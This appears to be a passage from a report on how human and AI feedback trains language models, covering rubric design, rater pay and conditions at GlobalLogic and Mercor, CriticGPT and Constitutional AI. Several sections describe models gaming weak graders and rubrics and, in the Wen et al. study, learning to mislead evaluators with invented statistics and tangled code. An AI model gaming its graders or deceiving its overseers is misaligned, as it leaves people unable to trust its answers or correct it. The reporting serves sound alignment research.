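On other projects, people do only one part of this work. Some grade other people's rubrics, and some write an ideal answer to fit an existing rubric. Others apply rubrics to a model's work, such as a financial memo or a legal brief, according to Fortune (2026). In an account excerpted by Longreads, a screenwriter describes typing rubrics into an online table and queuing on a 24-hour Zoom call to discuss a task with a reviewer.

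Sometimes a laboratory wants rubrics only for requests that its model can't yet handle. The writer then has to find a "stumper", a request that makes the model fail, before writing any criteria. One retail specialist, who tried asking for inventory dashboards, told Dzieza that finding a stumper sounds easy but is really hard.

In the most elaborate projects, a team of professionals plays the staff of an invented company, such as a mining firm deciding whether to enter the data centre business, and produces a hundred or more emails, presentations and forecasts. Another team uses these files to write requests that the model fails to answer well, with an ideal answer and a rubric for each.

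The wording of each criterion matters because the grader will apply it literally or, worse, loosely. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) includes rules for a model that writes rubrics, and they would suit a person too. Each criterion should have a yes-or-no answer and include the correct value. For example, "Correctly cites creatinine as 0.9 mg/dL" is a good criterion, but "Mentions the creatinine value" is a bad one because an answer with the wrong number would meet it.

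### Errors by the grading model

A model in training can learn what its grader wrongly accepts. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by training a small model with either a weak grader, GPT-4o mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. They then had three leading models judge the same answers with the same rubrics. At regular intervals, they took the criteria for which the model had just begun to receive credit and measured how much of that credit all three judges rejected.

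| Grader used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The damage also appeared on HealthBench, where the model trained with the weak grader reached 0.293 and then lost a quarter of its improvement, although that grader kept giving it higher marks. The model trained with the stronger grader reached 0.316 and was still improving when training ended.

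Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. In 36% of the mistakes, the grader accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer did not say, and in 29% it accepted a related but different point.

Careful writing might prevent some of these errors. A physician could split "explains that antibiotics do not treat colds and says when to get urgent help" into two criteria, so that an answer with only one of these points can't earn credit for both. A better grader, such as GPT-OSS-120B, is the more obvious remedy, but it costs much more to run than GPT-4o mini.

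### Meeting every criterion with a worse answer

Even a perfect grader can only apply the criteria it has. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a medical model using the stronger grader, then compared it with the original model. Judges using the rubrics preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but when the same judges compared the answers without the rubrics, they preferred the original on 78.4%.

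On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were 1.07 points more complete but 0.85 points less accurate, 1.10 less relevant and 2.91 less concise. Their overall quality fell by 1.02 points.

The researchers think this happens because rubrics mostly list things to include. In the rubrics they examined, such criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that checked for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. A model can raise its score by adding facts, warnings and headings, and some of the added facts will be wrong. An expert can list what an answer needs much more easily than they can list all the ways it might mislead or ramble.

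These results are limited because the judges were language models and each version of the experiment was run only once. The training rubrics also came from an automated collection. HealthBench's physicians gave more weight to errors and unwanted content (22.5%), and their rubrics might have produced a better result. But the same pattern appeared when the researchers scored the trained model's answers with HealthBench's rubrics.

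The emphasis on completeness may also explain why physicians scored only 0.13 when they answered HealthBench's questions without AI. When they could edit answers from OpenAI's April 2025 models, they scored 0.48, compared with 0.49 for the models alone. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports OpenAI's caution that doctors don't normally write chat-style replies. The experts who wrote reference answers for *WHBench* averaged 94 words, while models typically write 200 to 500. A short answer may be all a patient needs and still miss most of a 12-item rubric, so the 0.13 score is poor evidence that physicians give bad advice.

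Researchers have proposed several remedies. HealthBench Professional adjusts its scores for length, as *InclusionMed* (2026) notes. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes randomly leaving out some criteria at every training step, so that the model never has a fixed list to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a way to repair faulty rubrics before training, and developers could combine the two methods.

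Training on rubrics can make answers shorter. *Autorubric* (2026) reports an experiment that used 402 prompts and expert-curated criteria to test how well a model followed complicated instructions. The model's answers became a third shorter, while the number with a perfect score rose from 21 to 30 out of 81. Adding material probably gains little when the task is to follow exact instructions. The average training score still began to fall after the third pass through the data.

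Other qualities are hard to list. Dzieza found an advert for an expert in North American teenage humour who could explain it in clear, logical language. Such an expert could specify the slang and cultural references, but a joke could include them all and still not be funny. A developer can address this by also asking for an overall judgement, either from people comparing whole answers or from a grader that treats the rubric as guidance, as in Gunjal's most successful version.

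Experts may be most useful for describing what an answer should avoid. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the model-written criteria about mistakes to avoid, the trained model's score stayed at 37.2%. They suspect these criteria were too vague, because predicting a model's most common or serious errors often requires human intuition and knowledge of the field. They did not test whether criteria about mistakes would have worked better if physicians had written them.

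## Pay, time limits and job security: Google's raters and Mercor's contractors

Many of the people who judge answers for Google's AI products work for other companies. One is GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary that calls them raters. GlobalLogic and its staffing agencies pay raters an hourly wage for ongoing work. Mercor hires its specialists as independent contractors for one project at a time. Both groups have complained about shrinking time limits and sudden dismissals.

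### Google's raters at GlobalLogic

Ricardo Levario, a former schoolteacher, became one of GlobalLogic's first 25 "super raters" in May 2023. He graded and rewrote AI responses and drafted detailed instructions for training Google's products, according to *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025). GlobalLogic was hiring up to 20 people a week that summer. It had about 1,800 raters in January 2025 and about 1,400 by May, after laying off hundreds.

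Super raters usually have a master's degree or doctorate, but Fraizer reports that they do the same kind of work as "generalist" raters. The hourly rates below come from an employee-run survey that raters attached to their demands in the Alphabet Workers Union's *GlobalLogic Pay Parity Letter*.

| Role | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist rater | $16.00 | $17.47 | $19.57 |
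| Super rater | $20.00 | $21.85 | $30.00 |

At the average rate, a full-time generalist would earn about $36,000 a year and a super rater about $45,000. Some super raters who joined in 2023 started at $28 to $32 an hour, so later recruits often earned much less for the same job. About 70% of promoted workers who answered the survey received no raise. Fraizer reports that raters hired through staffing agencies earned only around two-thirds of their colleagues' wages because the agencies took a cut. Temporary staff and agency workers also went unpaid on public holidays.

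### The time allowed for each answer

Human Resources Director's *When the people training AI are training themselves out of a job* (2026) summarises what raters told the Guardian in 2025 about their deadlines. One rater had 30 minutes to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words, until GlobalLogic cut the limit to 15. Another, Rachael Sawyer, had to complete dozens of tasks a day, each within 10 minutes.

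Halving the time limit cuts the time for checking by more than half, because the rater still has to read the whole answer. Reading 500 words takes about two minutes. If the answer contains ten factual claims, a rater with 30 minutes has 2.8 minutes to check each one, and a rater with 15 minutes has 1.3. In 1.3 minutes a rater may be able to look up a date, but probably can't compare two medical sources.

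Workers at Google's contractors were already complaining about speed when the company's chatbot was Bard. In Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, workers at Appen and Accenture describe reviewing Bard's answers at high speed for as little as $14 an hour.

Google used to encourage raters to skip answers they lacked the expertise to judge. In late 2024 it told them to rate the parts they understood instead, according to *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, which cites a TechCrunch report. *Ghost Workers* is by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), part of the Communications Workers of America, and the advocacy group TechEquity.

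Partial ratings can be useful if the developer knows which parts the rater left out. A person without medical training can tell whether an answer about chemotherapy is clear and polite, but an engineer would be wrong to read that person's high score as approval of the treatment advice. One agency worker on a GlobalLogic project described an answer that recommended ginkgo for tardive dyskinesia, a movement disorder. The worker knew this was wrong, but another rater might have approved it.

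A Google spokesperson told the Guardian, in a statement quoted in Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, that ratings help the company measure its systems but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". The ratings could still affect what users receive if Google's engineers use them to choose between versions of a product. Levario's work also included rewriting, which goes beyond measurement.

### The dispute over discussing pay

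On 21 January 2025 Levario and other union members used GlobalLogic's internal chat channels to send colleagues a survey about pay and conditions. Two weeks later the company restricted the channels. Levario complained to Hitachi, and GlobalLogic fired him within days for violating the new policy. Eidelson (2025) reports in *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* that the union then took the case to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the US agency that protects workers' right to organise.

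The case depends largely on what the policy covered. Employers can sometimes ban all non-work conversation during working hours, but if they allow some, they generally have to allow talk about pay too. In a recording the union gave to journalists, a manager encourages staff to share jokes and memes but says money, days off and benefits are subjects for private meetings. The recording supports the union's account of the policy, although one manager's remarks do not prove why the company fired Levario.

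GlobalLogic later fired another super rater, Michael Bailey, after he shared a recording of his own disciplinary meeting in a private union chat. It also fired a worker who had warned colleagues that new management duties might affect their right to join the union. GlobalLogic declined to comment for Fraizer's article. Google says that Hitachi employs the raters and is responsible for their conditions. Google also says that it audits its suppliers against a code of conduct.

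In August 2025 more than 200 people working on Google's AI products lost their jobs in at least two rounds of layoffs, with little or no warning. In Sakshi Post's *Google lays off over 200 AI contractors*, an agency report based on a WIRED investigation, the super rater Andrew Lauzon says he asked why and was told only that there had been a "ramp-down on the project". Many workers thought the company was retaliating for their complaints about pay and conditions, and some feared they had trained the AI systems that replaced them, as Goreja (2025) also reports from WIRED.

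The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, and more than one may be. It would suggest retaliation if GlobalLogic dismissed a larger share of union members than of other raters on the same project, and replacement if a model did the same ratings afterwards. GlobalLogic hasn't published information on either.

The raters' position also depends on whether Google is legally one of their employers. In April 2026 the NLRB ruled that Google was a joint employer of a different group of workers, at Accenture, and ordered it to bargain with their union. Google said it would appeal (Smith, *Google Will Appeal NLRB's Joint Employer Ruling*, 2026). By 21 April both Google and the union had asked appeals courts to review the decision (Bloomberg Law, *Google Tries for Circuit Lottery Win in NLRB Joint Employer Case*, 2026).

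Even if the union wins, the ruling won't automatically cover GlobalLogic's raters, because the board would have to examine how much control Google has over their work. Without such a ruling, workers at each of Google's seven to ten AI contractors would probably have to bargain separately. Google could then end its contract with any company whose workers won better terms.

Some groups have nevertheless gained from organising. In 2023, raters working on Google Search won a raise from as little as $10 an hour to $14. In 2024, people working on Google Help for Accenture negotiated a contract that guaranteed remote work, six weeks' severance pay and 30 days' notice of layoffs.

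### Finding work at Mercor

Mercor began as a recruitment platform for overseas engineers and moved into training data after AI developers kept asking for professionals who could produce it. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million every day. That averages about $133 each, or three hours' work at $45 an hour, but a particular contractor's earnings could differ widely from the average.

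The fullest account of working at Mercor is Josh Dzieza's article in The Verge. Dzieza interviewed more than 30 data workers, most of whom asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation. One of them, Katya, the former journalist who wrote rubrics, found the company through a LinkedIn advert for copywriting at $45 an hour or more. The advert led to a video interview with an AI called Melvin, which seemed so suspicious that she closed the page.

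Several weeks later, still out of work, she accepted an invitation to apply. Melvin, a male voice with no face, asked specific questions about her CV. To accept the job offer, she had to sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software.

The news site Bianet reports that Mercor claims to accept only 1–2% of applicants, and that it has rejected experienced AI workers and people with doctorates who cannot tell why. Bianet says that AI interviewers at such companies assess how logically candidates think from their rhythm, pronunciation and pace. If so, the interview could favour fluent speakers over people who judge answers carefully. OpenAI's screening test for InstructGPT was closer to the job, because candidates had to rank answers and write their own.

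Katya enjoyed her first project and thought the pay was good. Mercor paused it after two days, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it had been cancelled. She had been saving for the first and last months' rent on a flat. Her next offer arrived on a Sunday evening, and the introductory meeting was 45 minutes after she signed the contract.

On that project, managers would announce that tasks were coming in half an hour, and everyone would rush to claim them before they ran out. A later project resembled the first one she had liked, but now she also had to find requests that made the model fail, in the same amount of time and for $8 an hour less. Almost every Mercor worker Dzieza interviewed described the same pattern of rising demands, shorter time limits and falling pay.

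Other reporting supports parts of this account. Futurism reported that Mercor suddenly dismissed thousands of data workers in 2025, then rehired them for a similar project at much lower pay. Amanda Brown, a biology professor who worked for Mercor and another company, told the New York Times that the pay looked attractive at first but the hours grew and the deadlines tightened.

Some work also ends because the training succeeds. Carolina Perez Sands, a speech and language pathologist, trained models in Portuguese and creative writing for Mercor. She told a Wall Street Journal podcast that a model had learned from her corrections within about a week and no longer needed them. She has since moved into sales.

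Many people still take the work because it can pay very well. Data vendors offer some bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors hundreds of dollars an hour, according to Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025). Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) gives a higher figure in its title. In an excerpt published by Longreads, Dzieza writes that people can make decent money if they work fast, get lucky and have the right expertise. One of his interviewees, a television writer he calls Chris, had no other income.

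A high hourly rate does not help much if there is little work. Victoria, a communications specialist who worked for a data vendor that Bianet doesn't name, went from billing 20 hours a week to billing three hours in total over her last two weeks. The client had cut the time for each task, and the number of people competing for tasks had tripled. At $100 an hour, that drop would cut average weekly earnings from $2,000 to $150.

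### Monitoring and the data breach

Mercor tracks working time with a program called Insightful. Chris told Dzieza that it timed him to the second and recorded everything he did on his computer. Mercor could deduct time that the software classed as unproductive, and if he went several minutes without typing, he got a message asking whether he was still working. Typing is a poor measure of this kind of work, because someone reading a long answer carefully may not type for several minutes.

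Mercor says it needs the software to record hours accurately and prevent cheating. A spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that some contractors had used AI to rate AI outputs. Customers who pay for human judgement have a legitimate interest in preventing this, but Mercor could check for AI use without deducting pay when someone stops typing.

Monitoring also creates records that someone can steal. In April 2026 Mercor faced at least seven proposed class actions after a data breach. According to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026), the plaintiffs say the breach exposed recordings of job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers. They also accuse Mercor of sharing monitoring data with clients and using recorded interviews to train AI models. Plaintiffs in one suit claim that the company broke federal rules by sharing background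 checks with its partners.

Mercor strongly disputes the claims and says it responded quickly to the breach, which also affected other companies. Meta paused its work with Mercor while it investigated. Mercor's gross revenue still grew to an annual rate of about $2 billion by June, up from $760 million four months earlier, according to Bianet.

### Employee or contractor

In the United States, independent contractors have no general right to the minimum wage, overtime pay or compensation for injuries at work. In return, they are supposed to control how and when they work. A data vendor saves money by using contractors, but if it controls their work too closely, a court may decide that they are employees.

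Moneywise describes the dispute over whether contractors like Mercor's are really independent as unresolved, with cases still open. The accounts from Mercor support both sides. Contractors can turn down projects and have other clients, as independent professionals do, but Mercor sets time limits, monitors their screens and removes people who miss its targets.

Other companies in the industry face similar disputes. In April 2026 Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims about contractor status, unpaid waiting time, monitoring and psychological harm, according to Bianet. A settlement does not establish whether the workers were employees. Surge AI also faces claims that it misclassified workers. *AI Training Platform Misclassifies College Workers, Suit Says* (Morse, 2026) describes a proposed class action brought in July against another company that recruits people to train AI models,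 on behalf of thousands of college students and others.

### A union survey of data workers

AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The two organizations tested the questions on union members, then posted the survey on major social media sites and shared it through workers' networks. Respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. Their jobs included rating chatbot answers, checking search results and reviewing harmful content.

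The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, which comes to $22,620 over a full year. A quarter relied on public assistance, and only 23% had health insurance through their employer.

| Employment status | Share of respondents | Median hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Part-time employee | 45% | $14.60 |
| Full-time employee | 36% | $21.00 |
| Independent contractor | 19% | $20.50 |

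About two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% received pay for this time. Someone paid for 29 hours at $15 an hour earns $435 a week. Three unpaid hours of waiting reduce the real hourly rate to $13.59, and eight reduce it to $11.76. More than half of respondents also received no pay for time spent on qualification tests.

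More than half of the respondents who had to meet an estimated time for each task thought it was often too short for accurate work. Only 14% considered the standards for keeping their job completely clear. Thirty-one percent had experienced a suspension, usually without pay. A worker at Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, lost access for three months and regained it through a sympathetic manager. The worker suspected that automated software had caused the suspension.

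These figures do not describe all US data workers. People with complaints have more reason to answer a union's survey, and the union has an interest in showing that conditions are bad, but workers who feared retaliation may not have answered. In OpenAI's survey of its InstructGPT annotators, by contrast, respondents had reason to answer favorably because the company asking the questions also paid them.

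The report also gives the share of independent contractors as 19% in one place and 23% in another. Its headline figure that 87% of respondents "regularly" received tasks without adequate training includes people who said this happened about once a month. The survey is better evidence that low pay and unpaid waiting exist at several vendors than of exactly how common they are.

Respondents also valued the flexible hours and the chance to work from home, and many wanted to stay if pay and conditions improved. About a third had a disability. One person had moved to online work after catching COVID three times in a job on a university campus, and another worked while her daughter played or slept. Some had made friends with colleagues they had never met in person, and others took pride in becoming good at evaluating answers.

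This dependence can also weaken workers' bargaining position. Someone who cannot travel to a workplace may accept low pay because there are few other jobs they can do. The flexibility is a benefit, but the fact that many people want these jobs doesn't show that the pay is fair.

### Labelling toxic text in Kenya

Discussions of RLHF often mention the workers in Kenya who labelled toxic text for OpenAI in 2021 and 2022. They worked for Sama, a data vendor. Fraizer cites a 2023 Time investigation that found OpenAI's Kenyan contractors had earned less than $2 an hour.

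The Sama workers' labels trained a safety filter. For a filter, a worker reads a passage and marks whether it contains something such as hate speech or violence. A model learns from many labelled passages to recognise similar ones, and the developer can use it to catch harmful text. The Sama workers did not choose the better of two answers, so their labels did not train a reward model. OpenAI recruited InstructGPT's annotators separately.

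Of the work at GlobalLogic, Rachael Sawyer's is the closest to that of the Kenyan workers. Her project trains Google's AI to filter out hateful and violent material. Generalist raters at GlobalLogic earn at least $16 an hour, more than eight times as much as the Kenyan workers, although living costs are also much higher in the United States. Sawyer refused to sign a waiver acknowledging the risk to her mental health, which red teamers also face. GlobalLogic did not pursue the matter.

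### What the conditions do to the data

Strong testimony supports the claim that bad conditions lead to careless judgements, but nobody has measured this directly. AWU-CWA, TechEquity and the journalists did not check the accuracy of anyone's work. The union and TechEquity argue that poor conditions produce riskier AI systems, which is plausible, but their evidence does not show it.

A Telus worker described having five paid minutes to check a YouTube video that might last three hours. At $14 an hour, five minutes earns $1.17. Someone who takes ten minutes gets the same amount, which works out to $7 an hour. Under payment rules like this, a careful worker earns less per hour than a careless one unless the company detects the difference in quality.

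Payment can also distort red teaming. On one Outlier project, people had two hours to make a model fail and were paid only if they succeeded. This encourages them to repeat attacks that already work instead of trying unfamiliar ones. It may also make the model look weaker than it is if the company keeps no record of the failed attempts. Paying by the task caused a related problem for Anthropic in 2022.

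Fear of removal can lead workers to underreport their hours, which makes a company's records inaccurate. When Chris thought he was taking too long at Mercor, he switched off Insightful while he read the instructions or finished a task, and did that work for free. He had seen a colleague mention on Slack that they had gone over the time limit, and by the next day the colleague was gone from the project.

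If a task takes five hours but everyone switches off the timer at the limit of three and a half, Mercor's records will make the limit look sufficient, and managers might shorten it again. One retail specialist's limit fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half, and she turned to chatbots for help.

Accuracy targets can have a similar effect. GlobalLogic expected at least some of its raters to be 97% accurate. This is reasonable for questions with a clear answer, such as whether a link works. But on OpenAI's summary project, even the researchers often disagreed. If a reviewer marks such judgements right or wrong by personal opinion, nobody can reach 97% honestly. The best way to keep the job is then to guess what the reviewer wants, which makes annotators look more consistent without improving the answers.

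Workers also need a way to challenge mistakes. One Outlier worker with business expertise said that someone without it had marked down their work. Managers discouraged an appeal and told workers to raise their average by doing more tasks. At GlobalLogic, a new rule told content moderators not to ask one another too many questions. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic discussed difficult cases with annotators in shared chat rooms during their early projects.

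Secrecy is harder to assess. Mercor's managers refer only to "the client", and contractors who work out who it is aren't allowed to tell even their colleagues. This protects the client's plans and can also improve comparisons, since an annotator who knows which company's model wrote an answer might favour it.

But annotators sometimes need to know what a product is for. Katya's second project involved rating conversations that appeared to come from people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising English. If the product was a language tutor, it should have corrected their grammar, but constant corrections from a general assistant might have been annoying. A client could explain the purpose without revealing its name.

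Confidentiality also affects what the public learns. Workers told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that they wished people knew how unreliable the models were, but most would speak only anonymously. This makes their accounts difficult to check, and outsiders can't check the figures a vendor can give in response.

GlobalLogic or Mercor could measure the effect of time pressure fairly cheaply. The company could insert known errors into some answers, randomly give annotators either 15 or 30 minutes per answer, and compare how many errors each group found. Both groups would get the same hourly pay, with no penalty for using the full time. If annotators really found 80% of the errors in 30 minutes and 70% in 15, about 300 answers in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. With 1,400 raters, GlobalLogic could collect those judgements in less than a day.

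## Models that assist or replace the annotator: CriticGPT and Constitutional AI

Annotators can reward a correct answer only if they can tell that it is correct. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) lists this among the assumptions RLHF depends on. When annotators can't tell, training favours answers that merely look right. To address this, developers have tried giving annotators a model that points out faults, or letting a model judge the answers instead.

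### When a wrong answer is convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how serious the problem can be. They trained two small models, each with about 7 billion parameters, and had people judge answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which.

In the reading task, the model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people from Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. They could run the program and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

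The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, using one reward model that had learned from people who judged similar arguments without a time limit and another that had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This imitated the students, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

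| Task and source of the reward | Wrong judgements, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, untimed judgements | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved of the trained models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the answers were barely more accurate. In the first row, readers ended up doing worse than chance.

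Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained version invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics. It also argued consistently, whereas the original sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code. Its wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that a student wrote, while the original model's usually failed the first.

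Readers used the full three minutes for both versions, and students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so the evaluators had not become careless. The problem was the reward, because when Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often.

However, the time limit was severe. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which would take about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed. The experiment shows what can happen when people can't check an answer properly, but not how often careful annotators are misled. The researchers also didn't vary the time limit or the evaluators' skill.

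A model that replaces the annotator can have the same weakness. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a medical model in 2026, and a weak grading model kept giving it credit for points that stronger judges rejected.

### Helping people find faults: CriticGPT

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that OpenAI trained to criticise computer code. To train it, OpenAI needed code with known faults, so it paid contractors to create some:

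1. A contractor edited a program written by ChatGPT to add one or more subtle bugs.
2. The contractor described each bug as if they had found it while reviewing someone else's code.
3. The contractor ran an existing critic on the program, and was supposed to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
4. The contractor compared four critiques of the program. Models had written three of them, and the fourth consisted of the contractor's own descriptions.

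The contractor rated each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it caught the inserted bug, missed anything serious, complained about trivia or invented a problem. The contractor also rated the critique's overall quality and wrote a rationale. A more experienced reviewer checked a sample of the work.

Inserting bugs made critiques easier to judge. A contractor who already knows what is wrong with a program can quickly see whether a critique mentions it, but may struggle to verify an obscure complaint about unfamiliar code. Contractors agreed with one another more often when they had a description of a known bug. They tended to overrate their own descriptions, so in the final tests nobody rated their own critiques.

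OpenAI trained a reward model on these ratings and used it for reinforcement learning, as in ordinary RLHF. CriticGPT then produced 28 possible critiques of each program and kept the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + c × number of passages criticised

The number c controls how thorough the critique is. Suppose a critique with two comments scores 1.0 and one with five comments scores 0.4. If c is 0.1, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the short critique wins. If c is 0.3, the totals are 1.6 and 1.9, so the long one wins. Longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more false complaints, and OpenAI didn't know which balance would help annotators most.

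The people who wrote critiques for the comparison came from the group that produced ChatGPT's training data, had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. CriticGPT still caught substantially more of the inserted bugs, and annotators preferred its critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time.

The gap was smaller for mistakes that ChatGPT had made on its own and that an earlier annotator had noticed. People found these bugs more easily, partly because the set included only bugs that a person had already caught.

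| Critiques compared | First preferred |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT or a person alone | 62.8% |
| A person with CriticGPT or a person alone | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT or ordinary ChatGPT | 62.7% |

Contractors working with CriticGPT started from its comments and could delete, edit or add to them. They often deleted comments but less often added any. The resulting critiques were much more thorough than critiques contractors wrote alone, and about as thorough as CriticGPT's. The contractors mainly helped by removing false complaints, so these critiques contained fewer invented or trivial problems than CriticGPT's, though more than those written without its help.

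One example shows why that was useful. A program was supposed to open files only in a folder called "/safedir", but it checked only whether the file's path began with those characters, so it would also have opened files in "/safedir2". CriticGPT spotted this security hole. It also objected that the program opened files only for reading, although the user hadn't asked for a program that could change them.

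McAleese and colleagues thought people did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and partly because they sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved. Hiring more specialised annotators could solve the second problem.

CriticGPT also found faults outside programming. OpenAI ran it on ChatGPT training answers that one annotator had rated "flawless". When a second person reviewed a flagged answer with CriticGPT's critique, they lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. In a separate check without critiques, a second person gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. This is encouraging, but the 24% covers only answers CriticGPT had flagged, and the critiques may have swayed the reviewers.

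The critics did not significantly help contractors with hard competition problems. The contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two programs was correct and could not run either. OpenAI had generated many attempts at such problems to get correct solutions, and the researchers suspected that a single critique was too little effort to find the remaining bugs.

The most important experiment would be to train one model on assisted judgements and another on unassisted ones, then compare them. OpenAI considered this too expensive. Without it, nobody can be sure that catching more bugs produced a better model. McAleese and colleagues warn that critic models might remove some human biases and introduce new ones. If every annotator sees the same false criticism from a critic model, their mistakes will no longer average out.

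### Replacing harmlessness judgements: Constitutional AI

Anthropic had already gone further in December 2022 by having a model make some of the judgements itself. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted an assistant that would decline harmful requests and explain why. The assistant trained on the judgements of Anthropic's crowdworkers was too often evasive. The researchers wrote 16 principles about harmful behaviour for each of the method's two stages, called them a constitution, and used models to apply them.

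In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful receives a request meant to provoke a harmful reply, such as how to hack into a neighbour's wifi. It recommends an app. Anthropic then tells the model to criticise its reply based on one of the principles, and the model writes that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. When told to revise the reply, it advises the user against hacking. The model criticises and revises its reply four times, using a randomly chosen principle each time. Anthropic then trains a pretrained model to imitate both the revisions and helpful replies to ordinary requests.

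The critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but the revisions were still generally less harmful than the original responses. The largest model did almost as well when it skipped the critique. Anthropic kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

In the second stage, the newly trained model writes two replies to each harmful request. A separate model reads them with one of the principles, such as a request to choose what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say. It then picks reply A or reply B. Anthropic recorded how strongly the model favoured A:

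p = P(A) / [P(A) + P(B)]

P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities the model gives the two options. The reward model learns to match p instead of treating one reply as the winner. If p is 0.7, the loss is lowest when the gap between the replies' scores is log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. With an ordinary label, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens.

The researchers also tried having the judging model reason in writing before it chose. This made it so confident that p was usually close to 0 or 1, and the assistant learned to give extreme replies. They limited p to between 0.4 and 0.6, so the target gap could not exceed about 0.41.

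People still did much of the work.

| Material | Supplied by people | Supplied by models |
|---|---|---|
| Requests meant to provoke harm, first stage | 42,496 | 140,335 |
| Requests for help, first stage | 135,296 | None |
| Helpfulness comparisons | 135,296 | None |
| Harmlessness comparisons | None | 182,831 |
| Extra requests for reinforcement learning | None | 965,442 |
| Comparisons used to test the models | 18,409 | None |

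People therefore made about 43% of the comparisons used to train the reward model, including all the comparisons of helpfulness. Researchers also wrote the principles and the worked examples for the models. The method replaced the annotators who had judged which reply was more harmful, but not those who had written the prompts meant to provoke harmful replies.

In the tests, crowdworkers found the new assistant less harmful than one trained on human harmlessness judgements, without much loss of helpfulness. Anthropic told these crowdworkers that if two replies were equally harmless, they should prefer one that explained its objection over one that was evasive. The annotators who supplied the older training data had no such instruction, so the comparison was not quite fair. Some of the improvement may have come from this clearer standard, which human annotators could also have applied.

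After too much training, the assistant began adding stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to harmful requests. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help. AI feedback has a practical advantage here, because a developer can change a principle and have a model judge everything again without recruiting anyone.

### How AI feedback compares with human feedback

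*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) summarises a 2024 experiment in which people judged models trained on human feedback or AI feedback. They had no significant preference between the two for summaries or helpful conversation, but rated the model trained on AI feedback as more harmless.

The same paper repeats a common description of human feedback as "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback as the opposite. This understates human bias, since Anthropic's annotators often made the same mistake of overlooking dead links. But the distinction affects how useful extra judgements are. Asking more people corrects the mistakes they make independently, whereas a model that is right 80% of the time and always makes the same mistakes stays at 80% however many times it is asked.

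Recent models agree with people fairly well, though results depend on the task. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged suggestions for improving software. At first it approved 43% of the suggestions it should have rejected. Adding one sentence that told it to be more conservative raised its agreement with the human majority from a kappa of 0.40 to 0.48, and the newer GPT-5.5 reached 0.591. Human experts agreed with one another at 0.724. The real gap may be wider, because a majority verdict is usually easier to match than one person's.

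*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) reports a simpler check, in which a model's ranking of two answers matched people's preference in 41 of 57 cases (72%). Those cases exclude another 39 pairs that people judged equally good. The 72% rate is close to the rate at which InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another, but the sample is small, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 82%.

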